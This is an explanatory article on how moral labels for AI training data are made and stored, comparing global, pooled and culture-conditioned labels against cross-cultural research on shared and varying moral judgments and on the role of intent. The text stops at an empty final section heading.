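# Universal and Culture-Specific Moral Labels in AI Training Data

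## Moral labels, annotators and the choice between one verdict and several

A moral label is a recorded verdict that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. It judges a described act or a piece of text as, for example, "wrong", "acceptable", "offensive" or "unsafe". The people who give these verdicts are called annotators, and a dataset often has many of them. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compares eight datasets, one of which holds about 153,000 ratings of how offensive 4,600 texts are, given by 4,300 people. Some moral verdicts are much the same in every society researchers have studied, and others vary. Dataset builders therefore have to decide whether to store one verdict for the whole world or several, each tied to the community that gave it.

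### How a moral label is made

An annotator receives an item, a short description of something to judge, along with a question and a set of permitted answers. For example, the item might describe a 28-year-old man who tells his father that he will not marry the woman his father has chosen for him. The question might be "Did the son do something wrong?", with yes and no as the answers. The wording of the question partly determines what the answers measure. If the question is instead "Would people in your community say the son did wrong?", annotators give a perceived-community judgment, meaning what they believe their community thinks. An annotator who privately sides with the son may well answer yes.

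Suppose ten annotators then judge the item, five in country A and five in country B. Researchers call this a crossed design because annotators from both countries judge the same item. If each country's annotators had judged different items, nobody could tell whether a difference in their answers came from the countries or the items. All five annotators in A see nothing wrong. In B, four say the son did wrong and one disagrees. The developer now needs a rule for turning ten answers into one. The simplest is a majority vote, which comes out six to four, so the dataset records "acceptable". This is a pooled label, a single verdict that combines all the annotators' answers regardless of country.

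A pooled label depends heavily on who is in the annotator pool. If a share *s* of the pool comes from A and the rest from B, and opinion in each country stays as it was, the expected share of "acceptable" answers is *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), or 0.2 + 0.8*s*. This is more than one half when *s* is above 0.375. A developer who hires four people from A and six from B should therefore expect the label "acceptable", while one who hires three from A and seven from B should expect "wrong".

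A model then trains on the result. In a simple case, the model outputs a probability *p* that the act is acceptable, and training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. A common penalty for an item labeled "acceptable" is −log *p*, which is smallest at *p* = 1, so the majority label pushes the model toward certainty about a question that split the annotators six to four. If the developer trains on the ten separate votes instead, the average penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. This keeps the disagreement but does not record which annotators disagreed, and 60 percent describes neither country, since support for the son is 100 percent in A and 20 percent in B.

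Engineers call the stored labels "ground truth". In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this truth is a product of human consensus, and that machine learning assumes a single neutral truth largely for technical convenience. They add that the values of the people who commission the labels enter through the instructions, which annotators seldom have a way to contest. Suppose the instructions for the son's case say to mark an act wrong only if it harms someone or violates a right. An annotator in B who thinks that sons owe their fathers obedience then has to answer "not wrong", so the developer pays to recruit annotators in B but doesn't record their moral views. The paper is theoretical, and experiments are needed to measure how much instructions change moral labels in practice.

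### Three ways to store the verdict

A global label is one verdict per item, meant to hold for users everywhere. It is easily confused with a pooled label, which is a verdict reached by combining people's answers, wherever it is used. A panel of ethicists could issue global labels without polling anyone, and a developer could pool the votes of a single town and sell the model only there. A label is both pooled and global when a company pools whatever answers it has and ships the model worldwide.

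A culture-conditioned label records a verdict along with the community that holds it. The son's refusal is labeled "acceptable" for A and "wrong" for B. The second label means "wrong, according to most annotators in B", which is a claim about people in B that a better survey could show to be false. A global label of "acceptable" instead trains the model to treat the act itself as acceptable. Because each verdict is tied to a community, a culture-conditioned dataset gives no answer until someone picks the community. If a man who grew up in B and lives in A asks a chatbot whether he wronged his father, the developer still has to decide whether he gets A's verdict, B's or both.

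A mixed scheme has a shared core of global labels, with local labels for the remaining items. Suppose that in a second item the father locks his son in a room until he agrees to the marriage, and annotators in both countries call that wrong.

| Scheme | Son refuses his father's choice | Father locks son up until he agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Global labels | acceptable | wrong |
| Culture-conditioned labels | A: acceptable; B: wrong | A: wrong; B: wrong |
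| Mixed scheme | A: acceptable; B: wrong | wrong |

The mixed scheme may be the obvious compromise, but it needs a rule for deciding which labels belong in the core. If a bare majority of all annotators is enough, the verdict on the son's refusal is included and B's objection is lost. If every community must be unanimous, a few careless answers can keep almost any label out. Advocates of global labels mostly argue that they protect people whom local custom treats badly, while advocates of several verdicts mostly point to the users whom a foreign verdict would misjudge.

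### What "universal" can mean

Someone who calls a moral judgment universal may mean that people everywhere agree on it, that they share an abstract value but apply it differently, or that the judgment is valid regardless of who agrees. The son's case shows how these three claims differ.

Annotators in A and B can reach the same verdict because of different values. If they all find the refusal acceptable, those in A might say that a grown man chooses his own wife, while those in B might say that the father had already promised his son to another family, and that a family keeps its word. If the item's author then deleted the earlier promise, the two countries' verdicts might differ, so it is risky to assume that agreement on one item extends to similar ones. Agreement doesn't establish validity either. If every annotator in both countries condemned the son, a critic could still hold that all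 of them were doing him an injustice.

Now suppose that everyone in both countries thinks a son must respect his father, but in A he shows respect by telling his father the truth to his face, and in B by marrying the woman. The two countries then reach different verdicts from the same value. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case from fieldwork among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. In Western countries, a haircut during that time isn't disrespectful to the dead man. Ritual purity also mattered to the Brahmins, so the shared value is only part of the explanation. A shared value may also be unsound. Everyone might prize family reputation above a son's happiness and be mistaken to do so.

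There is decent evidence for shared values at this level of abstraction. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared three sets of surveys, covering 67, 19 and 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values behaved like meanings that members of a culture share with each other but not with outsiders. The son's refusal sets his autonomy against his tie to his father, both of which people rate highly, so much depends on how much conformity a son owes. But these surveys measured general priorities, and a developer cannot use them to determine how a given community would decide the case.

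The number of people who agree with a moral verdict neither supports nor refutes the claim that it is valid. A philosopher may hold that every adult has a right to refuse a marriage, even if all ten annotators vote against the son and none of them cares about personal choice. Philosophers have long disputed whether any moral verdict is valid in this sense, and a dataset builder will not settle the question. But the builder can't quite avoid it. When A and B disagree and the dataset stores A's answer for both, the builder needs a justification for imposing that answer on B, either its validity or a more practical ground such as law or company policy.

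### WEIRD samples

Much of the doubt about universal agreement goes back to *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which introduced the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The paper cites a count of research subjects in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, a period when psychologists presented their results as findings about people in general. 68 percent of the subjects came from the United States, and 96 percent came from Western industrialized countries as a whole, which have about 12 percent of the world's population.

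This matters more because WEIRD people are frequent outliers, as Henrich and colleagues found when they reviewed comparative studies in fields from visual illusions to economic games. Their discussion of morality draws on three ethics distinguished by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his coworkers. Under an ethic of autonomy, people judge acts by harm, rights and justice. Under an ethic of community, they judge acts by the duties of a person's role. Under an ethic of divinity, they consider whether an act degrades something holy in the person. The son has done nothing wrong under the ethic of autonomy, since he is an adult and has harmed nobody in the usual sense, but there is a serious case against him under the ethic of community. Western subjects rely mainly on autonomy, while people elsewhere also draw on the other two.

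Some of the paper's moral evidence is weaker than the rest. The paper cites psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, whose highest level consists of reasoning from abstract principles of justice and individual rights. A meta-analysis of data from 27 countries found such reasoning in every Western urban sample and in no small-scale society. But Henrich and colleagues describe that level as the moral code of most Western constitutions, so low scores elsewhere may reflect the design of the scale as much as people's moral reasoning.

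The paper is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its authors expect a full accounting to find many similarities between human populations, but they argue that WEIRD samples alone can't show which traits are shared. For moral labels, that is a reason to check whether people agree on the son's case before assuming they do, but it is not a reason to assume they disagree. Annotator pools are also skewed, though not in exactly the same way as psychology's samples.

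### Moral foundations and the cultural map

Moral foundations theory, which draws partly on Shweder's three ethics, sorts moral concerns into finer types. Atari and colleagues' version has six. Care means protecting others from harm, equality means equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality means rewards that match effort or merit. Loyalty covers duties to one's group, authority covers respect for rank and rules, and purity covers avoiding contamination and degradation. According to the theory, such concerns are universally available but contextually variable, which is close to the claim that people share values but apply them differently. Two annotators may both care about the father's authority and the son's welfare, weigh them differently, and give opposite answers.

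The foundations describe moral concerns rather than verdicts. They have also been hard to measure across countries. An earlier questionnaire failed a test of comparability in 27 countries, so equal scores in two countries might not have reflected equal concern. Atari and colleagues built a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations, partly to fix this.

Researchers often use the World Values Survey, a series of interview surveys on religion, family, politics and social life, for a broader picture of where values differ. It has run since 1981 in more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. Its joint file with the European Values Study for 2017 to 2022 covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

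The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a chart with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular values and measures how much weight religious doctrine carries. The second runs from survival to self-expression. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains this second axis as the autonomy that individuals have from kinship obligations when they plan their lives, which is very close to the son's case. The chart also groups countries into named cultural zones by shared values and history. These zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the "Latin America" zone.

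The same page describes humanity as in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression" toward secular and self-expressive values. The surveys can show movement in that direction, but calling it moral progress is a claim about validity. A developer who takes labels from the self-expressive corner of the map because of that claim has made a moral choice that the survey data don't determine.

### Why country is a rough proxy for culture

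Saakyan and colleagues report that the two axes account for over 70 percent of the variation between countries. That figure describes national averages, but annotators are individuals. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that roughly 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. If both figures applied to the same answers, the position of a person's country on the map would account for about 14 percent of the differences between individuals (0.7 × 0.2). The two figures come from different questionnaires, so the 14 percent only gives a sense of scale.

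The 80 percent figure may be too high for moral labels, partly because random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries. The studies also used a framework built for work-related values, and opinions on marriage and fathers may depend more on country than opinions on bosses do. Taras and colleagues grant that schools, media and political institutions tend to stop at national borders and can make the people inside them more alike, but they cite countries such as Nigeria as counterexamples. The British created Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Henrich and colleagues note that even in the United States, college graduates reason about morality almost entirely within the ethic of autonomy, while other Americans also use the ethics of community and divinity. Five annotators with degrees from the capital of B could easily side with the son,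 and the dataset would record their answer as B's verdict.

Researchers still use country because it is easy to record and carries some information. In six datasets, Saakyan and colleagues found that the cultural zone of an annotator's country helped to predict safety ratings even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Safety datasets record some mixture of country of birth, residence and nationality, but not the culture that annotators identify with, so the team had to decide which country to count. They preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence because recent migrants may not have adopted the new country's values. They also trusted nationality less than country of birth, since annotators with several passports may report whichever one pays best on the platform.

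## Moral judgments that most studied societies share

Value surveys measure what matters to people in general. Ethnographies, anthropologists' written accounts of societies they have lived in, give more direct evidence of moral judgments because they often report which acts people praise and condemn. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing a disputed resource, and respecting other people's property.

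The list comes from the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morals are solutions to problems that people solve better together than apart. Suppose two men want the same field. If they fight, even the winner may be too badly hurt to farm it. They can avoid this by splitting the field, by having the weaker man give way, or by leaving it with whoever was there first. According to the theory, people come to see each of these settlements as morally good, which is why they value fairness, deference and property. The theory predicts that no society will condemn any of the seven behaviors, except where the behavior interferes with a larger form of cooperation.

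### Seven behaviors in 60 societies

The ethnographies came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive in which anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject. The 60 societies are a stratified random sample from six world regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, including work by a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year. Two authors read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three resolved every disagreement through discussion. The result was 962 verdicts from 761 paragraphs.

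Of these, 961 were positive. The one exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't intimidated by anyone. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property. Positive judgments were about equally common in all regions.

This is strong evidence about the direction of the judgments, but the coding rules made approval easy to record. A paragraph counted as approving if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights," phrases an ethnographer can use without reporting what anyone in the society thinks. The first two coders were also testing their own theory. Their agreement with the third coder was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources. However, the coders disagreed only about whether a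 paragraph contained approval or no moral judgment, so stricter coding would probably have produced fewer approvals but no more condemnations.

Gaps in the ethnographic records are a bigger problem. Curry and colleagues found approval for an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviors per society. They found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, but of dividing disputed resources in just nine. Thin records explain some of this, since societies with more paragraphs in the records tended to show approval for more of the behaviors (a correlation of 0.43).

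The study could have missed some disapproval, especially of behaviors for which it sampled few societies. If a share *q* of all societies disapproved of a behavior, the chance of finding no disapproval in *n* independently sampled societies would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For property, with *n* = 54, that chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 0.05, so it is unlikely that many more than one society in 20 disapproves. For dividing resources, with *n* = 9, it falls to 5 percent only when *q* is about 0.28, so the study can't rule out that a quarter of societies disapprove.

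The sources are also old, dating from 1704 to 2009 with a median of 1967. For Korea, the paper illustrates its findings with a village study from 1971, which is weak evidence of how annotators in Seoul would answer today.

### Word counts in 256 societies

Hand-coding is slow, so in *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to another 196 societies. They compiled a word list for each of the seven values from their own suggestions, those of five colleagues who knew the theory, and a database of related words. For example, "clan" and "supermom" count toward family values, and "split the difference" counts toward fairness. A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics belonged to each list. To turn the percentages into yes-or-no answers, they fitted a statistical model to the original 60 societies to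 predict from a paragraph's words whether the human coders had found the value there.

| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts add generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
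| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

These percentages don't measure approval. As Alfano and colleagues acknowledge, a passage that calls helping one's family good gets the same score as one that calls it bad. The method also produces many false positives. Human coders found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The model flagged 110 of these but also 469 others, so about four in five of its flags were wrong. It classified 80 percent of paragraphs correctly, but marking every paragraph as lacking family values would have been correct for 94 percent.

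The team argues that the model probably overestimates by about the same amount in the new societies, where the vocabulary is similar, so the values are probably about as common there as in the first 60. That seems reasonable, but the main evidence for universal approval is still the hand-coded study.

The new paper is more useful for its counterexamples, which came from a manual reading of some of the passages. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Among Sarakatsani herders in Greece, even the victims admired an animal thief who got away with it. The !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. Two ethnographers contradict each other about the Navajo. One reports that people must repay every debt, while the other finds no moral obligation to return a gift. At least some of the apparent variation may therefore come from the ethnographers.

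Alfano and colleagues interpret most of these cases as competition between values, such as courage outweighing property. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk exception in the same way. But with seven values to choose from, a defender of the theory can explain away almost any counterexample this way. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory, and mentioned utilitarians who give kinship no special weight and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that their survey had looked for such views and found none, so they are probably outliers. That is a fair answer about whole societies, but it is less helpful to a dataset builder, whose annotators may well include a few people with such views, because the archive doesn't show how opinion varies within a society.

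### Sacrificing one person to save several

Experiments can test how people weigh one consideration against another, which ethnographies seldom record. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by letting or making one person die. The best-known example is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

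Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, gave dilemmas of this kind to 659 people from Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada in an online survey. Both the Russian and the Western participants thought it less permissible to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. They also thought it less permissible to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than without it. By the last two standards, pushing the man is worse than pulling the switch. An online survey in four countries is limited evidence that these distinctions are universal.

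In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 70,000 responses to three sacrificial dilemmas in ten languages. They found the same qualitative pattern of preferences across countries, but its strength varied substantially. This variation was linked to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones.

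Differences in strength can change yes-or-no labels even when countries rank the actions the same way. Suppose that in country C, 80 percent of people accept pulling the switch and 55 percent accept pushing the man, while in country D the figures are 65 and 30 percent. Fewer people accept pushing in both countries, but a majority vote labels it "acceptable" in C and "wrong" in D. A developer could instead store "pushing is worse than pulling the switch" as a global label and make only the yes-or-no verdict depend on the country.

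The answers also depend on the question. In another comment on Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite an experiment in which people were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged the two acts equally impermissible. A dataset that mixes answers to "Would you do it?" and "Is it permissible?" could therefore show disagreement that comes only from asking different questions.

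### Whether every society condemns harm

Bloom suspects that harm is closer to the core of morality than property or bravery. He argues that if you walk up to someone anywhere in the world and punch them in the face, you will have to answer for it. He describes this as an intuition, though he also cites studies in which very young babies react to physical attacks as wrong. Curry and colleagues reply that whether people judge harm to be wrong depends on the context. They predict that people will condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defense, and be neutral about some harm in contests, such as those over mates. They had not tested this prediction, and harm was not one of their seven categories, but their material shows that a rule against harm can leave many questions unsettled.

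Many societies excuse harm done in revenge. Earlier surveys cited in the paper found that people were supposed to take revenge in 48 of the 80 societies with data. In another sample, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and 38 of those considered it a moral duty. The paper's codebook counts avenging a relative's death as helping family. Some of the 961 positive verdicts may therefore be approvals of killing, which a developer's safety team would surely label "unsafe".

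Societies also differ in whom they count as a victim. The codebook defines respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least", so a society that forbids theft at home but celebrates raids on its neighbors still counts as respecting property. In some of the 60 societies, people could own other people. Under those property rules, a slave who ran away would be guilty of stealing from his owner, and respect for property, the value the coders found most often, would count against him. Curry and colleagues also note that some societies have treated rape as a form of theft, which suggests they saw the woman's husband or father as the wronged party.

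People can even disagree about who is harmed. Smith and Kurzban argue that India's norm against killing cows has led to overgrazing and starved both people and cattle. Curry and colleagues reply that some people regard the cow as their mother. Those people see the slaughtered cow as a victim, while a critic of the norm is more concerned about the hungry, so both can say they oppose harm. If researchers count whatever a community believes to be harmful as harm, the claim that everyone condemns harm becomes nearly true by definition and no longer helps predict what a community will judge to be wrong.

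Bloom's example avoids all these difficulties. The victim of the punch is a person standing in front of the attacker, the injury is obvious, and the attacker has no excuse. The narrower claim that people nearly everywhere condemn unprovoked violence against members of their own community is very plausible. Nobody has shown that the same agreement extends to violence against enemies, slaves or animals.

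### Which items can share a verdict

A developer can reasonably give an item a global label if it involves only one of these values, the victim belongs to the same community as the person acting, and nothing excuses the act. For example, if a man takes his neighbor's fishing boat one night and sells it, the label "wrong" fits the ethnographic evidence well. But the coders recorded only whether approval was present, so the evidence doesn't show what share of people in any community would agree. A developer who wants to train a model on probabilities still has to poll annotators.

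Now suppose the man takes the boat to get his sick father to a hospital. Respect for property then conflicts with helping family, and most of the 60 societies approve of both. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages in which such values conflicted, nine of them between family and group. Their impression was that societies rank the values differently, some putting family before the group and others the reverse. But they did not measure this, so their results can't show how to label this case.

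Even people who share a tradition may disagree about such cases. The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on the paper, points out that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. A culture-conditioned label marked "Confucian" would have to leave out one of these views.

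The son who refuses his father's choice of wife is an even harder case. Curry and colleagues suggest that deference may explain why people in traditional societies condemn those who elope against their parents' wishes. Their seven values include deference but not autonomy, so counting them favors the father, though a different list might have favored the son. Wong doubts that the scheme has room for autonomy, which the value surveys found important to people nearly everywhere.

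The developer would need to ask annotators in both countries about the exact case of the father who locks his son in a room, even though it may seem a safer candidate for a global label. Curry and colleagues note that some people consider it honorable to punish a child who defies the family over marriage, and such people might see locking the son in as discipline.

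## How much intentions count in different societies

The ethnographic evidence supports a global label of "wrong" for a man who takes his neighbor's boat at night and sells it. Another man might take the boat by mistake, believing in the dark that it was his own. The intent effect is how much more severely people judge a deliberate wrong than the same act done by accident. Many psychologists consider it a human universal, and they have good evidence from industrialized countries, where even eight-month-old infants respond to what someone meant to do. If intent counted equally everywhere, a developer could give the second man's act a global label too.

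Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies that live by hunting and gathering, herding or gardening, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

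### Deliberate and accidental versions of the same act

The researchers told 322 people short stories about a man who commits one of four violations: striking someone, stealing a bag, poisoning a well, or eating a food that the community disapproves of. In one version, he acts deliberately. In another, he acts by accident, for example by tripping and hitting someone or mistaking another person's bag for his own. Two further versions didn't state his intent but gave him either a reason to do the act or a reason not to, such as a bag that held expensive items or one that held nothing of value. Giving a reason changed people's judgments about as much as stating the intent, so the team merged the deliberate version and the one with a reason to act into "high intent" and the other two into "low intent".

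Each participant heard four stories and used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. The three ratings were correlated, so the team analyzed them jointly.

High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about five. If half the people who hear a low-intent story rate the act "bad" or worse (odds of 1 to 1), about 83 percent would rate the high-intent version "bad" or worse (odds of 5 to 1).

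The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and the team found no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. Using a statistical model, they estimated that high intent would multiply the odds by roughly 3 in a society where the effect was one standard deviation below average, and by roughly 8 where it was one standard deviation above.

The two null results warrant some caution because the samples were small. The study had 322 participants across ten societies, an average of about 32 per society and about 16 on each side of the comparison for any one violation. The Himba responded to intent in at least one of the four stories. Yasawa, with 66 participants, was the only society where people did not respond to intent in any of them.

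### Theft and food taboos

The size of the effect also depended on the violation. High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo, though the food taboo result narrowly missed statistical significance. If half the listeners rated the low-intent version "bad" or worse, about 95 percent would rate the high-intent version that way for theft, 88 percent for poisoning and 60 percent for the food taboo.

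Earlier Western studies had also found that intent matters less for violations of purity, such as eating forbidden food, than for harm. Barrett and colleagues found that societies differed about the role of intent in cases of harm but not in the case of the food taboo. The effect size for differences between societies was 1.54 for theft, 0.50 for poisoning, 0.45 for striking someone and 0.00 for the food taboo. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, intent made a large difference to how people judged theft and poisoning. Among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans it made little or none, even though participants across the ten societies rated these two violations as the worst for the victim. A developer who assumes that societies differ only in their judgments about purity would therefore be wrong about the role of intent.

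The ten societies still didn't all agree about food. Clark Barrett, the study's lead author, gave details in the comments on *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), a Cognition and Culture blog post that criticizes the study. People in Los Angeles were neutral about eating dog meat, whether or not the man knew what it was. The Hadza considered eating snake meat bad in both cases. Intent made little difference in either place, but the verdicts differed, so an item about food may still need culture-conditioned labels.

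The weak effect for food may also depend on how researchers write the stories. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review newer experiments whose stories gave matched information about intent for disgusting and harmful acts. Intent counted equally for both, including in Iran, where purity is a prominent moral concern.

### Which excuses people accept

In the second part of the study, a man always strikes someone, but his reasons vary:

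- **Self-defense:** the other man is attacking him.
- **Necessity:** he has to get to a bucket to put out a fire.
- **Insanity:** he has a history of mental illness.
- **Mistake:** he thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the two men were only playing.
- **Different moral beliefs:** he thinks it is praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up, though his community disagrees.

People accepted self-defense and necessity as strong excuses in all nine societies tested. They often judged the act as about neutral, and in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa they even praised the man who defended himself. Insanity and mistake were strong excuses in those two places but did not excuse the man on Yasawa. The man's own moral beliefs did not make people judge him less harshly in any society. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) notes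 that nobody collected this part of the data among the Himba.

One possible explanation is that a bystander can see a knife or a fire but has to take the man's word that he made a mistake. The study didn't test this.

The finding about moral beliefs matters for culture-conditioned labels because it suggests that annotators won't excuse an act just because the person who did it thinks it's right. But the man in the story defies his own community, so the result doesn't show how people would judge a foreigner who follows his community's customs.

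Barrett and colleagues conclude that the role of intent in moral judgment varies across societies, even for serious harm. However, their data support the claim that people in every society take someone's reasons into account in at least some cases.

### Whether the ratings can be compared

Dan Sperber, the social scientist who wrote the critical blog post, doubts that the study supports even its claim about variation. He complains that Barrett and colleagues don't discuss which local concepts, if any, correspond to "moral", and he doubts that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean the same thing in all ten places. He also suspects that the Yasawans misunderstood the task. They gave almost the same mild rating to every act, so they may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. Local customs could also have affected their ratings, since Yasawans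 find it more acceptable to steal from outsiders, such as tourist resorts, than from fellow villagers, and the theft in the story takes place between strangers.

Barrett conceded that some or even all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories, but he argued that they were making moral judgments. Participants who called an act very bad also tended to want the man punished and to expect others to think badly of him, whereas people don't want to punish something that is bad in a non-moral sense, such as food. Experienced ethnographers had also helped design the stories and checked the translations by translating them back.

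That is a good answer to the doubt about whether the ratings were moral, but it doesn't help with Yasawa, because someone who points to the middle of every scale will also give three matching answers. The part on excuses is better evidence. It shows that Yasawans were not giving every story the same rating, since they judged self-defense and necessity more leniently than other reasons for striking someone.

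### Norms against guessing what others think

A second study in Fiji offers a stronger test. Anthropologists in parts of the Pacific have described "opacity of mind" norms, which hold that people cannot know what others think and should not speculate about it. Yasawans hold such norms. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians (Fijians of Indian descent) and 561 people from the United States and Canada. Indo-Fijians also live in close family networks but do not have opacity norms.

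The researchers added stories about failed attempts, in which someone means to do harm but causes none. A person who judges mainly by intent should consider a failed attempt worse than an accident, while one who judges mainly by outcome should consider the accident worse. The table shows how the groups rated how good or bad the act was on a five-point scale.

| Group | Failed attempt compared with accident | Deliberate violation compared with accident |
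|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 milder | 0.29 harsher |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 harsher | 1.36 harsher |
| United States and Canada | 0.50 harsher | 0.66 harsher |

Only the Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts. The difference is small and barely statistically significant, but a habit of pointing to the middle of the scale would shrink it and could not reverse it. Yasawans still judged deliberate violations the worst, so they gave intent some weight.

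The Indo-Fijian results don't fit well with the idea that Westerners are unusually focused on intent. The gap between ratings of deliberate and accidental violations was about twice as large among Indo-Fijians as among North Americans. McNamara and colleagues warn that groups may use rating scales differently, which could account for some of this difference, but the result still counts against a simple split between the West and everyone else.

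Although the stories stated what the man knew and wanted, Yasawans rated the accidents as neither accidental nor deliberate. They may have doubted that the accidents were accidents. Yasawans believe in sorcery, and the researchers suggest they may suspect hidden intentions behind misfortune. If so, Yasawans may disagree with the other groups partly about what happened and only partly about how much intent should count.

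In a follow-up experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want before they judged a story. Yasawans who listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who listed actions. The Canadians' ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. McNamara and colleagues infer that Yasawans can readily judge by intent when something draws their attention to it. However, the task also included a question about whether God rewards or punishes people for their thoughts, which may have suggested that bad thoughts deserve punishment.

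### Kinship and strict liability

Curtin and colleagues propose a broader explanation based on kinship. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the two clans can agree that he did it, but each will have its own view of whether he meant to. When everyone has relatives on one side or the other, there is no neutral judge, and it may be safer to ignore intent and settle the case by its outcome. Where family ties are looser, people choose their partners more freely, so it helps to know what someone intended.

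To test this, the team scored the ten societies from the 2016 study on practices such as cousin marriage, polygamy and clan ownership of land, then reanalyzed the original ratings. People in societies with stronger kinship judged accidents more harshly. Each rise of one standard deviation in kinship intensity went with a rise of 0.29 standard deviations in severity. For deliberate acts, severity hardly changed with kinship intensity.

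The evidence for kinship as the cause is fairly weak. The data are correlational, and kinship intensity has only ten values, one for each society. The main model has a term for each participant but none for each society, so its result probably looks more precise than it is. The two Western samples also had the lowest kinship intensity, which makes it hard to separate kinship from everything else that distinguishes them. The Indo-Fijians are an exception to the pattern, with strong family ties and a large intent effect.

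Curtin and colleagues also searched the ethnographic archive for strict liability, which holds people responsible for harm they cause regardless of intent. They found enough information on 38 of 146 societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16, partly present in 10 and absent in 12. One of the partial cases comes from the Eastern Toraja of Indonesia, where two men spent a night on an eel-bridge and one cut the other's leg, mistaking it for an eel. The injured man bled to death, and the other paid a fine of two buffaloes.

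Barrett has since argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intent. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that most of the strict-liability cases concern killings, where the payment is meant to compensate the victim's family and needn't imply that anyone considers the killer wicked. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster on everyone, even if the couple didn't know they were related. But they do consider intent when someone breaks a neighbor's bucket. Someone who breaks it by accident is expected to apologize and replace it, while breaking it on purpose leads to a village assembly and punitive damages. Americans also ignore intent in some cases, such as speeding.

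These examples make a good case that the type of act matters, but the statistics don't show that it matters more than the society. Barrett and Saxe note that in the 2016 data, societies differed about twice as much in how they rated the four violations as in how much weight they gave to intent. But the larger difference is in how bad people considered each violation, whatever the man intended. The more relevant figure is how much the effect of intent varied with the combination of society and violation. In the 2016 study, that variance was 0.23 in a separate model, compared with 0.26 for society and 0.25 for violation in the main model. A developer can't predict the weight of intent well from either the society or the type of act alone.

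### What an item about an accident needs

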